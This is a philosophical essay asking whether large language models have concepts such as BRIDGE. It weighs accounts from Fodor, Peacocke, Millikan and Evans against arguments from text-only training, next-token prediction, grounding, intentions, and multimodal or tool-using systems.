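# Do Large Language Models Have Concepts? Evidence from Design, Behaviour and Internal Mechanisms

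## What it would take for a language model to have a concept

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a vast collection of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. Philosophers and psychologists mostly use the word "concept" to mean a building block of thought. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether language models have concepts. Engineers know how they designed the models, but finding out what the models learned is much harder. People also disagree about what any system would need in order to have a concept.

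A model that answers questions about bridges well can explain why a suspension bridge needs towers, and will advise the driver of an overweight lorry to go another way. It produces the word "bridge" in the right places. What more would have to be true for it to have the concept BRIDGE (capitals mark a concept as opposed to a word)?

The gap between word and concept exists for people too. Gareth Evans, author of the influential book *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), thought it was easy to learn to use a proper name to refer to its bearer. A temp who hears "leave it for Priya" can pass the message on, and so refer to Priya, without being able to tell her from anyone else in the building. Evans also thought that thinking about a person requires an "adequate Idea" of them, which is intellectually demanding. Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, points out that these claims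 are in tension if using a name to refer is already enough for thinking about its bearer.

Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, looks for concepts inside language models. She told Quanta Magazine (*Does AI Know What an Apple Is?*) that anyone who uses "apple" to mean apple needs the concept of an apple. She wants to find something in the network that represents apples and plays a causal role, linked to some inputs and outputs but not others. She acknowledged that this starting point is a theoretical commitment that not everyone makes.

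### Accounts of concept possession

People use "concept" both for a mental representation and for the information stored about the things it represents. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reserves the word for the representation, such as the one someone uses to think about bridges. It calls the stored information, such as what bridges typically look like and what they are for, a *conception*. Someone's conception can change a great deal and contain many errors while the concept still refers to the same things. Text is full of information about bridges, so a model that learned from text may well have something like a rich conception of them. That leaves open whether it has a concept for the information to attach to.

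In his 1998 book *Concepts*, Jerry Fodor defended the view that concepts are symbols in the head. This view rests on the representational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is a causal process that operates on internal symbols. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in their encyclopedia entry *Concepts*, give the example of Sue, who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben. Together these beliefs cause her to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. They can do so because the symbols CATHY and TALLER occur in both.

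*The Concept Concept*, a review by Keil and Wilson (2000), sets out Fodor's non-negotiable requirements for a theory of concepts. Concepts must be particular items in the mind that act as causes and effects, and they must apply to things in the world. They must combine into larger thoughts. People must be able to learn many of them, and different people must be able to share them. Fodor's own theory is that a symbol is the concept DOG because a law of nature connects it with dogs, which means roughly that dogs cause it. The symbol has no inner structure, and a thinker can have it without holding any particular belief about dogs.

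Fodor took RED as his model case, and Keil and Wilson doubt that the theory works even there. Someone who had never seen a red thing could get the concept from a bright light on closed eyelids, and someone with miswired colour vision could live among red things and acquire a different concept. Margolis and Laurence report a broader objection from Daniel Dennett. It can make good sense to say that a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, even though its program contains no representation with that content. If Dennett is right, it could also make sense to describe a language model as having thoughts about bridges because it responds sensibly about them, even if nothing inside it corresponds to BRIDGE.

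Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for concepts as items in the head. On the abilities view, having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. Michael Dummett argued that an inner symbol explains nothing by itself, because we can ask what makes it stand for cats just as we can ask this about the word "cat". The same argument applies to neural networks. If a researcher finds a pattern of numbers that appears in a model whenever the text is about bridges, we still have to explain what makes that pattern mean *bridge*. Defenders of symbols reply that the abilities need explaining too, and that representations better explain how a thinker can have an unlimited number of new thoughts.

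Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) tries to state exactly what a thinker must be like to have a given concept. Peacocke treats a concept as an abstract object, the sort of thing that a word can mean, and holds that its *possession condition* fixes which concept it is. His example is conjunction, the concept AND, in a passage that Fodor's review of the book quotes (*Unpacking a dog*, in the London Review of Books). To have the concept, a thinker must find certain inferences "primitively compelling", such as the step from *p* and *q*, held separately, to *p and q*, and must find them compelling *because* they have that form. The second requirement matters a lot for language models, because correct output alone would not show that a model meets it. A system could take the right step every time because its training text contained very similar sentences, and by Peacocke's standard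 it would then lack the concept.

The compelling inferences for BRIDGE are much less clear. Perhaps "it's a bridge, so it crosses something" belongs to the concept, while "it's a bridge, so it has a weight limit" depends on a fact about bridges. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2001) criticises this distinction between transitions that constitute a concept and transitions that depend on factual beliefs, and also argues that Peacocke's account is circular.

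According to inferential role theories, a state is the concept DOG at least partly because of its place in a network of inferences. Thoughts about Rover lead to it, and it leads to thoughts about pets and chasing cats. These theories have difficulty specifying which inferences count. Nobody wants one person's phobia of dogs to be part of the concept DOG, but Fodor argued that anyone who starts excluding beliefs will end up excluding all of them. Keil and Wilson answer that some properties are central because of their causal role. Almost every tyre is black, yet even children are sure that blackness has nothing to do with being a tyre. BRIDGE fits this answer fairly well, since carrying a load across a gap has a causal role that a coat of red paint does not. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, raise a further worry about models in particular. An inference can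 be correct or incorrect, and it is unclear whether statistical correlations between words have that property or only simulate it.

Ruth Millikan's *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds* (1998) describes a concept as a capacity to represent a thing in thought so as to collect and use information about it. Reidentifying the thing under varied conditions is central to that capacity. Different properties of a thing are apparent on different occasions, and an animal that learns something about milk today can use the knowledge tomorrow only if it recognises tomorrow's milk as the same stuff. In Millikan's example, someone stores "yogurt is good to eat" under a mental heart symbol and "there is yogurt in the refrigerator" under a mental diamond. Neither fact helps when the person gets hungry, because the person doesn't recognise that both are about the same thing.

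The capacity can also produce errors. When Millikan's mother was three, her father came home one night without his beard, and she insisted that he was "Uncle Albert". She was mistaken about who he was, and her mistake did not make the name "Uncle Albert" cover both men. Millikan concludes from such cases that what a term covers depends largely on the world and is not fixed by a thinker's inclinations to apply it. Members of what she calls a *real kind* resemble one another for a reason. Artefacts can form real kinds because people repeatedly copy the same designs, so bridges plausibly qualify. Millikan (2025) adds in *Unicepts* that the names of kinds have no definitions unless somebody has stipulated one. If so, reciting a definition of "bridge" is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the concept.

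These accounts are hard to sort into camps. Margolis and Laurence once listed Millikan under the abilities view but later moved her to the mental-representation side, because the abilities she means are abilities to produce and use representations. Fodor gave the name "pragmatism" to the view that having a concept is typically a matter of know-how. His own later theory was that having a concept means being able to think about what it refers to, which McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, says is still pragmatism. McGinn thinks someone can have a concept without being able to use it, much as a paralysed person has legs but cannot walk. On that view, a model could in principle have the concept BRIDGE and still fail every test for it.

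### The Generality Constraint

Evans's best-known claim about concepts, the Generality Constraint, concerns how they combine. *The generality of particular thought* states it in two parts. A subject who can think that *a* is *F* must be able to think that *a* is *G*, *a* is *H*, and so on, for some reasonable range of properties. The subject must also be able to think that *b* is *F*, *c* is *F*, and so on, for some reasonable range of objects. So anyone who can think that the bridge is icy and that the tunnel is closed can also think that the bridge is closed and that the tunnel is icy. If a creature could think only the first two thoughts, there would be little reason to say it had separate concepts of bridges, tunnels, ice and closure.

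Meeting the constraint takes understanding, and producing a string of words is not enough. Millikan (2021), in *Knowing What I'm Thinking Of*, illustrates this with a woman called Alice. To have an Idea of Alice, in Evans's sense, is to understand what it would be for Alice, as distinguished from everyone else, to be slim, to be walking, or to be the city mayor. A ten-line program that filled the template "the X is Y" with every noun and adjective in a dictionary would print all the right recombinations, but it would not meet the constraint because it would understand none of them.

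Millikan reads Evans's constraint as close to her own view. To carry a thought of Alice into a new judgment, a thinker has to grasp that the new thought and the old ones have the same object. This is know-how, which comes in degrees. Someone who knows how to recognise Alice can still sometimes fail to recognise her in the street. If that is right, the question of whether the model has the concept BRIDGE may not have a yes-or-no answer.

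How much recombination a thinker needs is also an open question. *The generality of particular thought* argues against a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one. Combining concepts often involves more than putting their parts side by side. Keil and Wilson observe that an arctic bicycle probably has studded tyres, although studded tyres are not a typical feature of the Arctic or of bicycles. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn claimed in 1988 that neural networks either fail to recombine systematically or succeed only by implementing a system of symbols.

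### Five conditions

Put together, the accounts supply five conditions against which to check a candidate concept.

1. **It unifies varied instances.** A rope footbridge and a motorway viaduct look nothing alike, and a thinker with BRIDGE can treat both as bridges.
2. **It recombines freely with others.** The thinker can go from bridges that are old or long to a bridge made of ice or a bridge for squirrels.
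3. **It supports inference.** If the island's only bridge is down and no boats are running, cars cannot get across.
4. **It can be misapplied.** A thinker who takes a tunnel for a bridge has made a mistake, and has not merely shown that the concept covers tunnels too.
5. **It is about something in the world.** BRIDGE concerns structures that people can drive over, and not only the word "bridge" and the company it keeps.

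Theorists differ over which of these are necessary:

| Condition | Mental symbols | Possession conditions | Inferential roles | Tracking the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unifies varied instances | Yes, through a causal law | Depends on the concept | Only indirectly | Yes, centrally |
| Recombines freely | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes, by degrees |
| Supports inference | Yes, but no particular inference | Yes, specific inferences | Yes, centrally | Yes, but no particular inference |
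| Can be misapplied | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Is about the world | Yes | Yes, most explicitly in later work | Not always | Yes |

According to the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Peacocke argues in his later work *Truly Understood* that reference and truth do more to explain concept possession than philosophers commonly suppose.

Misapplication is the hardest condition for causal theories to explain. Millière and Buckner use the stock example of a frog in which flies, and occasionally bees, cause a certain neural state. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents FLY-OR-BEE and is never wrong. The same problem arises for a model that labels a causeway a bridge. The model may have misapplied BRIDGE or correctly applied another concept, BRIDGE-OR-CAUSEWAY, and its outputs alone are not enough to determine which. The usual solution appeals to function.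 A state represents flies if evolution or learning selected it for its role in dealing with flies, and it misrepresents when something else triggers it. Training is a kind of learning, so a model's states could in principle have such functions.

A mistake is not by itself evidence against concept possession, either. Someone who thinks arthritis can occur in muscles is wrong about arthritis, but they need the concept of arthritis to make that mistake. So when a model gets something wrong about bridges, whether this is evidence that it lacks the concept depends on the kind of error.

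Theorists disagree most about the fifth condition. As Millière and Buckner report, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who defend an inferential role view of language models, point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither clearly refers to anything in the world. Keil and Wilson make a similar point against Fodor: people learn many concepts that never lock onto things in this world. These examples show that the condition can't hold for every concept. They give less reason to exempt BRIDGE from it, because bridges exist, and it would be odd to have the concept and not be thinking about them.

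Suppose the fifth condition does apply. Most philosophical theories of reference are now *externalist*, meaning that facts outside the thinker help determine what a concept refers to. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Hilary Putnam's example of two internally identical thinkers. In one thinker's world the rivers contain H₂O, and in the other's they contain a different substance, XYZ. The same mental representation refers to H₂O in the first thinker and to XYZ in the second. If externalism is true, a complete description of a language model's internals would not be enough to determine what its states are about, and a researcher would also need to know how those states came to be connected with the world.

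### How a language model works

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, and a fixed procedure, called an *architecture*, for combining them with an input. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer.

Text enters the model as *tokens*, which can be whole words or fragments of words. GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as the three tokens "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Tokens need not be meaningful units, and GPT-3, for example, treats "940" as one token and "941" as two. It would therefore be a mistake to identify a model's concepts with the tokens in its vocabulary.

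The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called a *vector*. At first, the token "bridge" gets the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or dentistry. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's vector with information from other tokens, weighted by their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can carry information about "class" to the vector for "it". Other units in the layer compute weighted sums of the numbers they receive, transform the results and pass them on. After several layers, the vector for "bridge" carries information about which kind of bridge the text is discussing.

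A network's *activations* at a given layer are the numbers it computes there for a given input. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay the same until somebody trains the model further. If a model has a concept of bridges, then presumably its weights hold the lasting capacity to use it, and its activations are where that capacity shows up on a particular occasion.

At the end of the stack the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far:

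P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", the model might give "be" the highest probability. During *pretraining*, an algorithm compares such predictions with the token that came next in the text. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over text and code that often total trillions of words. The result is a *base model*, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. *Post-training* turns it into something like a chatbot. Engineers train the model further on examples of good responses to prompts, and then on people's rankings of its answers. Neither stage involves writing rules about particular things, such as bridges.

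Researchers often call the result opaque, meaning that it is hard to interpret even when its weights are public. Official information about GPT-4 is scarce, but Meta released the weights of Llama 2, and anyone can inspect all 70 billion in its largest version. Doing so reveals very little. An optimisation algorithm set the weights, so no programmer can explain what a given one is for. Neural networks also tend to spread information across many units, and a weight that matters for bridges may matter for a thousand other things. Dennett could say with confidence that his chess computer had no representation about getting its queen out early, because somebody had written the program and knew what was in it. Nobody has that knowledge of a language model, so nobody can tell just by looking at the weights whether it has the concept BRIDGE.

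### Evidence before and after training

Millière and Buckner divide the evidence about language models into properties of untrained models and properties of trained ones. The properties of untrained models are the architecture, the learning objective and the training data. These and the model's size make up the *design evidence*, which is available before anyone examines what the model learned. Trained models provide *behavioural evidence* (what the model outputs under test) and *mechanistic evidence* (findings about its internal states and computations).

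Design evidence can settle some questions without any experiment, but usually only when combined with a theory. Someone who holds that a thinker can acquire the concept BRIDGE only through perceptual contact with bridges can conclude that a model trained only on text lacks it. An inferential role theorist could accept the same facts about training without drawing that conclusion. Other design arguments use mathematical proofs of limits on what certain kinds of transformers can compute, whatever their training data contain.

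But design evidence leaves much undetermined. A network trained only to predict text may also be able to translate between languages or solve mathematical problems, and Millière and Buckner argue that nobody can reliably predict all such capacities from the training conditions. They conclude that answering many questions about what a model can do requires studying the trained model itself. Peacocke's requirement on AND shows why studying only its behaviour may not be enough. The requirement concerns what produces the output, and two models could give identical answers even if only one of them takes a logical step *because of* its form.

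## Arguments from training: text-only data and next-word prediction

A base model learns from text alone, and it does so by predicting the next token. Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that one of these facts is enough to show that language models have no concepts, or at least none about anything outside text. If any of these arguments is right, we can conclude that a model lacks the concept BRIDGE without examining it. Each argument could be wrong about meaning or concepts, or about how models are trained, which has changed since Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known of these arguments in 2020.

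### Learning from text alone

Someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it only from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary will find each string of characters defined by more strings, and will never find out what any of them stands for. Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to pose the *symbol grounding problem* for AI programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière pose the same problem for language models, which compute with vectors, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023).

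Vectors differ from dictionary entries in that training places words that occur in similar contexts close together. "Bridge" should therefore end up nearer to "viaduct" than to "yogurt", and the arrangement reflects something about what the words mean. But adding a thesaurus to the dictionary would also show which words are similar, and that would probably not change the mind of anyone who found the dictionary example convincing.

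Bender and Koller hold that a language model cannot learn meaning because, as Millière and Buckner put it, its learning environment lacks the necessary connection between language and the world. Reasoning of this kind goes roughly as follows:

1. What "bridge" means depends on a connection between the word and bridges.
2. A model that learns from text encounters only the word's *form*, which is a string of characters and the patterns in which it occurs.
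3. Those patterns do not determine what the string is about.
4. So the model cannot learn what "bridge" means.

If the model's internal states have no other source of meaning, none of them is about bridges either, so the model fails the fifth condition for having the concept BRIDGE.

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen reply that a model's training text consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) adapt their example in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved, and repeats this to her maths teacher. Lucy has said something false about Peano, even though she could not recognise him and her only belief about him is wrong. The name refers to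 him when she uses it because she got it from people who use it for him. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, a model's word "bridge" can refer to bridges for the same reason.

This reply draws on Saul Kripke's theory of names, but Kripke thought that borrowing a name also requires an intention. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed the emperor's name, because they do not intend to use it for the same person. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention would have to be very undemanding, something like a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. They say they have no clear argument that models can have such an intention and have seen none that models can't. Millière and Buckner describe two bolder answers. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, since engineers build the model to continue past usage. Pepp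 argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to borrow a name.

Inheritance cannot explain every case. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare the way models inherit meaning to the way a photocopy does, but they point out that models also seem to introduce new names. For example, a model can draw a picture with keyboard characters and then name its parts. Nobody in the training data used those names for those parts, so there is no reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that we may credit the model with intentions if doing so gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour.

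The externalist reply seriously weakens the argument from text by showing that someone can refer to a thing they know only through other people's words, which the argument treated as impossible. It gives much weaker support to the claim that a model has concepts. The temp who passes on a message for Priya refers to her without having what Evans would call an adequate Idea of her. Similarly, a model could use the word "bridge" to refer to bridges and still lack the concept BRIDGE.

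### "Just" predicting the next word

Millière and Buckner find two mistakes in the common argument that a language model can't reason or use concepts because it is just a next-token predictor. They call this inference the *redescription fallacy*. The argument ignores post-training, which optimises the model for things other than predicting text, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured ancestors of eagles that left more descendants, but that explains little about how an eagle's eye works and doesn't imply that eagles can't see.

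Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why people who want a reductive description of a model stop at tokens, when they could say that it only crunches numbers. The natural reply is that predicting tokens is what the system is for, because training adjusted those numbers until the model predicted tokens well. But this reply assumes that a system's development history helps to determine what it is, and most chatbots are also trained in other ways after they learn to predict tokens.

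Grzankowski and colleagues compare Play-Doh with WD-40. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds and sold it as one. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company seems never to have reformulated the basic product for that purpose, so it is still a water displacer that happens to lubricate. Chatbots resemble Play-Doh because developers retrain them to answer questions and give advice.

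Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that fine-tuning still trains a model to predict the next token, since even a model that learns to answer questions is learning which tokens are likely to follow the question. This is a fair description of fine-tuning on example answers, but it fits reinforcement learning badly. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer that is scored as a whole, and the algorithm has no correct next token to compare with the model's choice.

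A base model hasn't been repurposed in this way, so the comparison with Play-Doh doesn't apply to it. Grzankowski and colleagues have another argument that does. They compare a system trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. The first can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not about how to whisk an egg. Since both systems predict tokens, prediction doesn't explain the difference. They see the same shortcoming in the "gene's-eye view" of evolution, which holds that natural selection works only on genes. Organisms copy and pass on genes, but biologists also need facts about whole genomes and organisms to explain evolution. Likewise, a model produces text token by token, but explaining the text requires knowing what relations among tokens the model has learned.

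Titus (2024) makes a more careful claim than "it's just prediction". According to Millière and Buckner's one-sentence summary, Titus argues that sensitivity to statistical properties explains the behaviour of language models better than sensitivity to meaning does. Concluding that models lack concepts requires a further premise, that a system has states with meaning only if their meaning helps to explain what it does. The baseball example does not answer Titus's argument, because the two systems may simply have learned different statistics. Grzankowski and colleagues do not claim that it does, and they leave open whether models are sensitive to meaning.

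A thought experiment from Hattiangadi and Schoubye seems to support Titus. In it, a community speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and happens to produce text with exactly the same statistics as ours. A model trained on their text would plausibly have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours, so the meanings of the words seem to make no difference to the model.

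It is not easy to change what the words mean without changing the text. People write "the bridge is closed" partly because bridges close. If "bridge" meant *cheese*, the world would have to be very strange for people to keep writing the same millions of sentences about ships passing under bridges. The test also gives the wrong result for human thinkers, at least if externalism is true. Putnam's two thinkers are identical inside, yet externalists still hold that the one who lives with H₂O is thinking about water.

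The rest of Titus's claim is a hypothesis about how models work. A model could predict text about a town by tracking which words tend to occur together, or by tracking where the town's bridge is and what the bridge connects. Either method would be a product of text statistics, so knowing the training objective doesn't tell us which one the model learned.

### From what a system is for to what it can represent

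Patrick Butlin's argument, published in 2021, avoids the redescription fallacy. Millière and Buckner cite it for the point that next-token prediction looks unsuited to giving a model's internal states the job of carrying information about the world. Butlin compares GPT-3, a base model from 2020, with an imagined chatbot that assesses medical symptoms. Both deal only in text. He concludes that GPT-3 lacks the concept SKIN and that the chatbot could have it, for these reasons:

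1. To have SKIN, a system must be able to use representations that refer to skin, and to recombine them systematically with others.
2. A state represents skin only if it has the function of carrying information about skin. That function is what makes it possible for the state to be wrong.
3. The parts of a system get their functions from what the whole system is for. A part has the function of tracking skin only if tracking skin helps the system to succeed.
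4. So we can work out what a system probably represents by asking what information it would need in order to do its job.

The medical chatbot's task is to reach a likely diagnosis and recommend what to do. By far the most likely way to do this is to build up a record of the patient during the conversation, for example that the patient has a red patch on one calf and lives in the tropics. If the record is wrong, the advice will probably be bad. GPT-3's task is to continue text in a probable way, which requires information about which words have appeared and which words tend to follow them. Butlin concludes that GPT-3 represents the word "skin" rather than skin itself.

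One objection is that GPT-3 seems to know facts, since it scored 64.3% on a trivia test without any worked examples. Butlin replies that true sentences tend to be common. GPT-3 could generate the claim that Richard I was king before John either because it represents that fact or because it represents that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He prefers the second explanation because GPT-3 can also be expected to reproduce common misconceptions.

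Butlin argues that people can't give GPT-3 a worldly function just by using it for worldly tasks. He distinguishes a thing's *proper function*, which guided how its makers produced or modified it, from a use that had no influence on its form. For example, people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but lubrication isn't its proper function. In his view, only proper functions determine what a system's states represent. Some theories base a thing's function on its present use instead, and people who accept them have less reason to agree with Butlin about GPT-3.

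The argument is weakest where it infers what information a system needs from the job it does. Butlin himself says that such inferences are uncertain. A system that predicts text may need information about more than text, since the best way to predict the next move in the written record of a board game may be to keep track of the board. In a blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively argue that prediction alone could therefore select for states that represent something other than words, most plausibly in restricted domains like games.

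Having the concept SKIN takes more than representing skin, so Butlin also asks whether the chatbot could meet Evans's Generality Constraint. He uses a distinction from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. An animal that can represent a green fruit and a blue bug might be able to represent a blue fruit, but only when one is in front of it. A thinker who meets the constraint more fully can represent a blue fruit without seeing one. Butlin expects good medical chatbots to combine representations in this way. If a user mentions a rash, the chatbot might hypothesise that it is shingles and choose its next questions to test that.

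Butlin argues that the chatbot could share our concepts of headaches and rashes even though it has never had a headache or seen a rash. People who know little about a subject share concepts with experts because they let the experts correct them. Suppose the chatbot calls a mark from a marker pen a "tattoo" and the user corrects it. If the chatbot then changes how it uses the word, it is deferring to other speakers much as people do. Understanding a word also doesn't seem to require the usual bodily experience. Zion Clark, an athlete born without legs, can understand "Smith kicked the winning penalty". Butlin allows that having some concepts may require certain experiences. PAIN and RED are the most likely candidates, while BRIDGE isn't a plausible one.

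When Butlin wrote, he could treat language models and chatbots as two kinds of system, but today's chatbots are language models that have gone through post-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière use premises very similar to his to argue that some of these models can represent the world. For a state to represent something, they require that it carry information about that thing, possibly through a long causal chain, and that it have survived some process of selection because it carries that information. Text links a model to bridges, for example, because the people who wrote it live among them. Post-training can then select for states that carry information about bridges when it favours accurate answers, since the accuracy of an answer about a bridge depends on the bridge.

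Post-training may not select a model's states for tracking the world. A human rater who compares two answers about a bridge's weight limit will prefer the one she believes, and if she is wrong, training will reward the error. One could therefore say that the model's states acquire the function of tracking what raters believe. A child whose parents correct her is in a similar position, though she can also go and look at the bridge. It is also possible that post-training mostly changes how a model talks and leaves its states concerning bridges as they were after pretraining. To tell whether training selected a particular state for the information it carries, a researcher would need to know what that state does in the model and how training changed it. The argument makes it plausible that post-training can produce states about the world, but it doesn't show that any given model has a state about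 bridges. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that having such states would not amount to understanding or to having a mind.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that Coelho Mollo and Millière's account is only another description of grounding, and that a description doesn't connect a word to anything. Cojocariu is right about descriptions, but Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that training, not their description of it, makes the connection. The same objection would apply to any theory of how human thoughts come to be about things.

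Stoljar and Zhang argue that models cannot think about the world even if they can think. As Millière and Buckner report the argument, a model could at best reach conclusions about bananas from premises about the word "bananas". No thinker could reason that badly all the time, the argument goes, so any thoughts the model has are about words. This depends on the assumption that all the model's premises are about words, which Coelho Mollo and Millière deny.

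### Outputs without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept much of externalism and still conclude that nothing a language model writes has meaning. They argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for intentions with an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to be saying that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that Sita said something false, because she intended to talk about the animal. They extend the point to all words, since any string of characters could have had a different meaning under different conventions. For example,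 "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada, and Sita's intention helps to determine which English she is speaking.

The intention doesn't have to be conscious. Sita has two concepts that go with the word "bat", and she has the required intention if one of them leads her to say it. If a model had a concept of flying bats and that concept caused it to write "bat", it would apparently have the required intention too. So the claim that models lack intentions depends largely on the claim that they lack concepts.

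Hattiangadi and Schoubye support that claim with facts about how the models are designed. They note that tokens need not be units of meaning, but alphabets don't mark such units either, and readers can still identify the words. They also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about mammals or cricket. This is true only until the model's layers adjust the vector to its context.

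Hattiangadi and Schoubye's other main example is a question about how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that the station is near the university. They say that a model has no memories about Jackson Heights, only information about which tokens occur together. They may be right, but they infer what is inside a trained model from how it was trained and do not examine the model itself.

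They have a better reply to people who think inferential role is enough for meaning. Suppose a model always uses "and" correctly, inferring the conjunction from two sentences and each sentence from the conjunction. An electrical circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages, and nobody thinks the circuit has the concept AND. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if the items it connects can already be true or false. This is a problem for anyone who relies on inferential role alone, but less of one for those who, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, have a separate account of how a model's states come to be about the world.

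Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about outputs, a system can have concepts without producing meaningful words. Anyone who thinks some animals have concepts already believes this.

### Plug-and-play

Nicholas Shea's book *Concepts at the Interface* is mainly about human thinking. In Shea's account, a concept combines freely with other concepts in general reasoning and gives the thinker access to information stored in specialised systems, such as those for vision, movement and emotion. Someone wondering whether to plant lavender by the front door can picture it there, imagine the bees humming, and recall that it grows well in south-facing spots. Shea calls this *plug-and-play*. The thinker plugs the concept into these systems and uses them to play out a situation.

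In *Distinctively Human*, a commentary on the book, Fisher argues that language models fail this test for having concepts. They cannot see, smell or pick lavender, so they can't simulate doing so. She also thinks they seem to have no long-term memory for storing facts about lavender. Instead, they generate a probable continuation from scratch each time, and it happens to express facts.

The point about memory is doubtful, since something in a model's weights must explain why it consistently answers questions about lavender correctly. Finding out whether this is stored knowledge requires studying the trained model. The lack of senses is a better reason, because developers know which inputs a model can take.

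Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, does not treat plug-and-play as a requirement. He regards "concept" as a theoretical term with several possible definitions. The definition could require everything he describes in humans, including working memory and control of attention, or only general-purpose combination, in which case young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals would have concepts. Shea starts by identifying concepts as whatever representations people use when they deliberate, so he allows that even free recombination may not be essential to them.

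He also questions whether text-only models lack every kind of specialised system. A model that learns from text which colours resemble each other may have a representation of colour that it could use to run simulations. But he agrees with Fisher that current chatbots don't think in the hybrid way that people do, and he considers this a deep difference. So we may be able to infer from a model's lack of senses that it doesn't use BRIDGE as a sighted person can, by picturing a lorry on one. Whether the model has the concept at all then depends on how we define a concept.

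### Images, tools and reinforcement learning

Many of the systems in use in 2026 take images as well as text, so the argument from text alone doesn't strictly apply to them, because its premise about the training data is false. Its defenders could reply that a grid of pixels is just more form. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that image input isn't sufficient for representing the world, since a model also needs the right learning history to represent anything beyond patterns in pixels, but they argue that it isn't necessary either. The argument does apply to text-only models, but it fails if borrowed reference is possible.

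Connecting a language model to a robot so that it can translate instructions into movement commands does not change what the model's internal states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière think recent *vision-language-action models*, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, are different. Developers train these models on a combination of images, language, the robot's own bodily states and records of its actions. Training preserves at least some of their internal states because those states help the robot achieve the right result in the physical world. Fisher's point about missing senses is much weaker for such a system. Shea thinks it might still lack what he calls a global playground, where a thinker combines information from different specialised systems into one picture of a situation.

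*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how a next-token predictor can choose actions when it runs in a loop that feeds each action's results back to it. GeneGPT, a language model that queries genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genetics benchmark on which models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A model with access to live traffic reports could find out that a bridge had closed that morning and send a driver another way. The causal link from the bridge to the model's states would then be much shorter than one through old text.

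By Butlin's standard, connecting a finished model to traffic reports is not enough to give it states about bridges, because this puts the model to a new use without changing it. If a company also trains the model by reinforcement, rewarding it when drivers arrive, then tracking bridges becomes part of what the model is for. Butlin's premises favour the view that a model trained in this way has states about bridges, though his conclusion about GPT-3 still has some force for a base model with no further training. But much reinforcement learning rewards something narrower, such as a correct proof or a program that runs, and it is hard to see how that would select for states about bridges.

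It may also be unclear what has the concept. A system of this kind can combine one or more language models with a database, a memory and ordinary code. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the base model, the whole system, or a loop that runs for a while and stops. Butlin's premises apply to whole systems, so they could support the conclusion that the route-finding system represents bridges without settling whether the language model inside it does.

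The new systems make less difference to the arguments of Titus and of Hattiangadi and Schoubye. Statistics might still explain everything a model does even when some of them concern images or rewards, so Titus's claim remains a hypothesis that needs testing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can also still hold that meaning requires intentions, since training data can't refute a theory of meaning. But their evidence that models lack intentions was inconclusive for text-only models, and it is harder to apply to a model that has learned to act on visual input.

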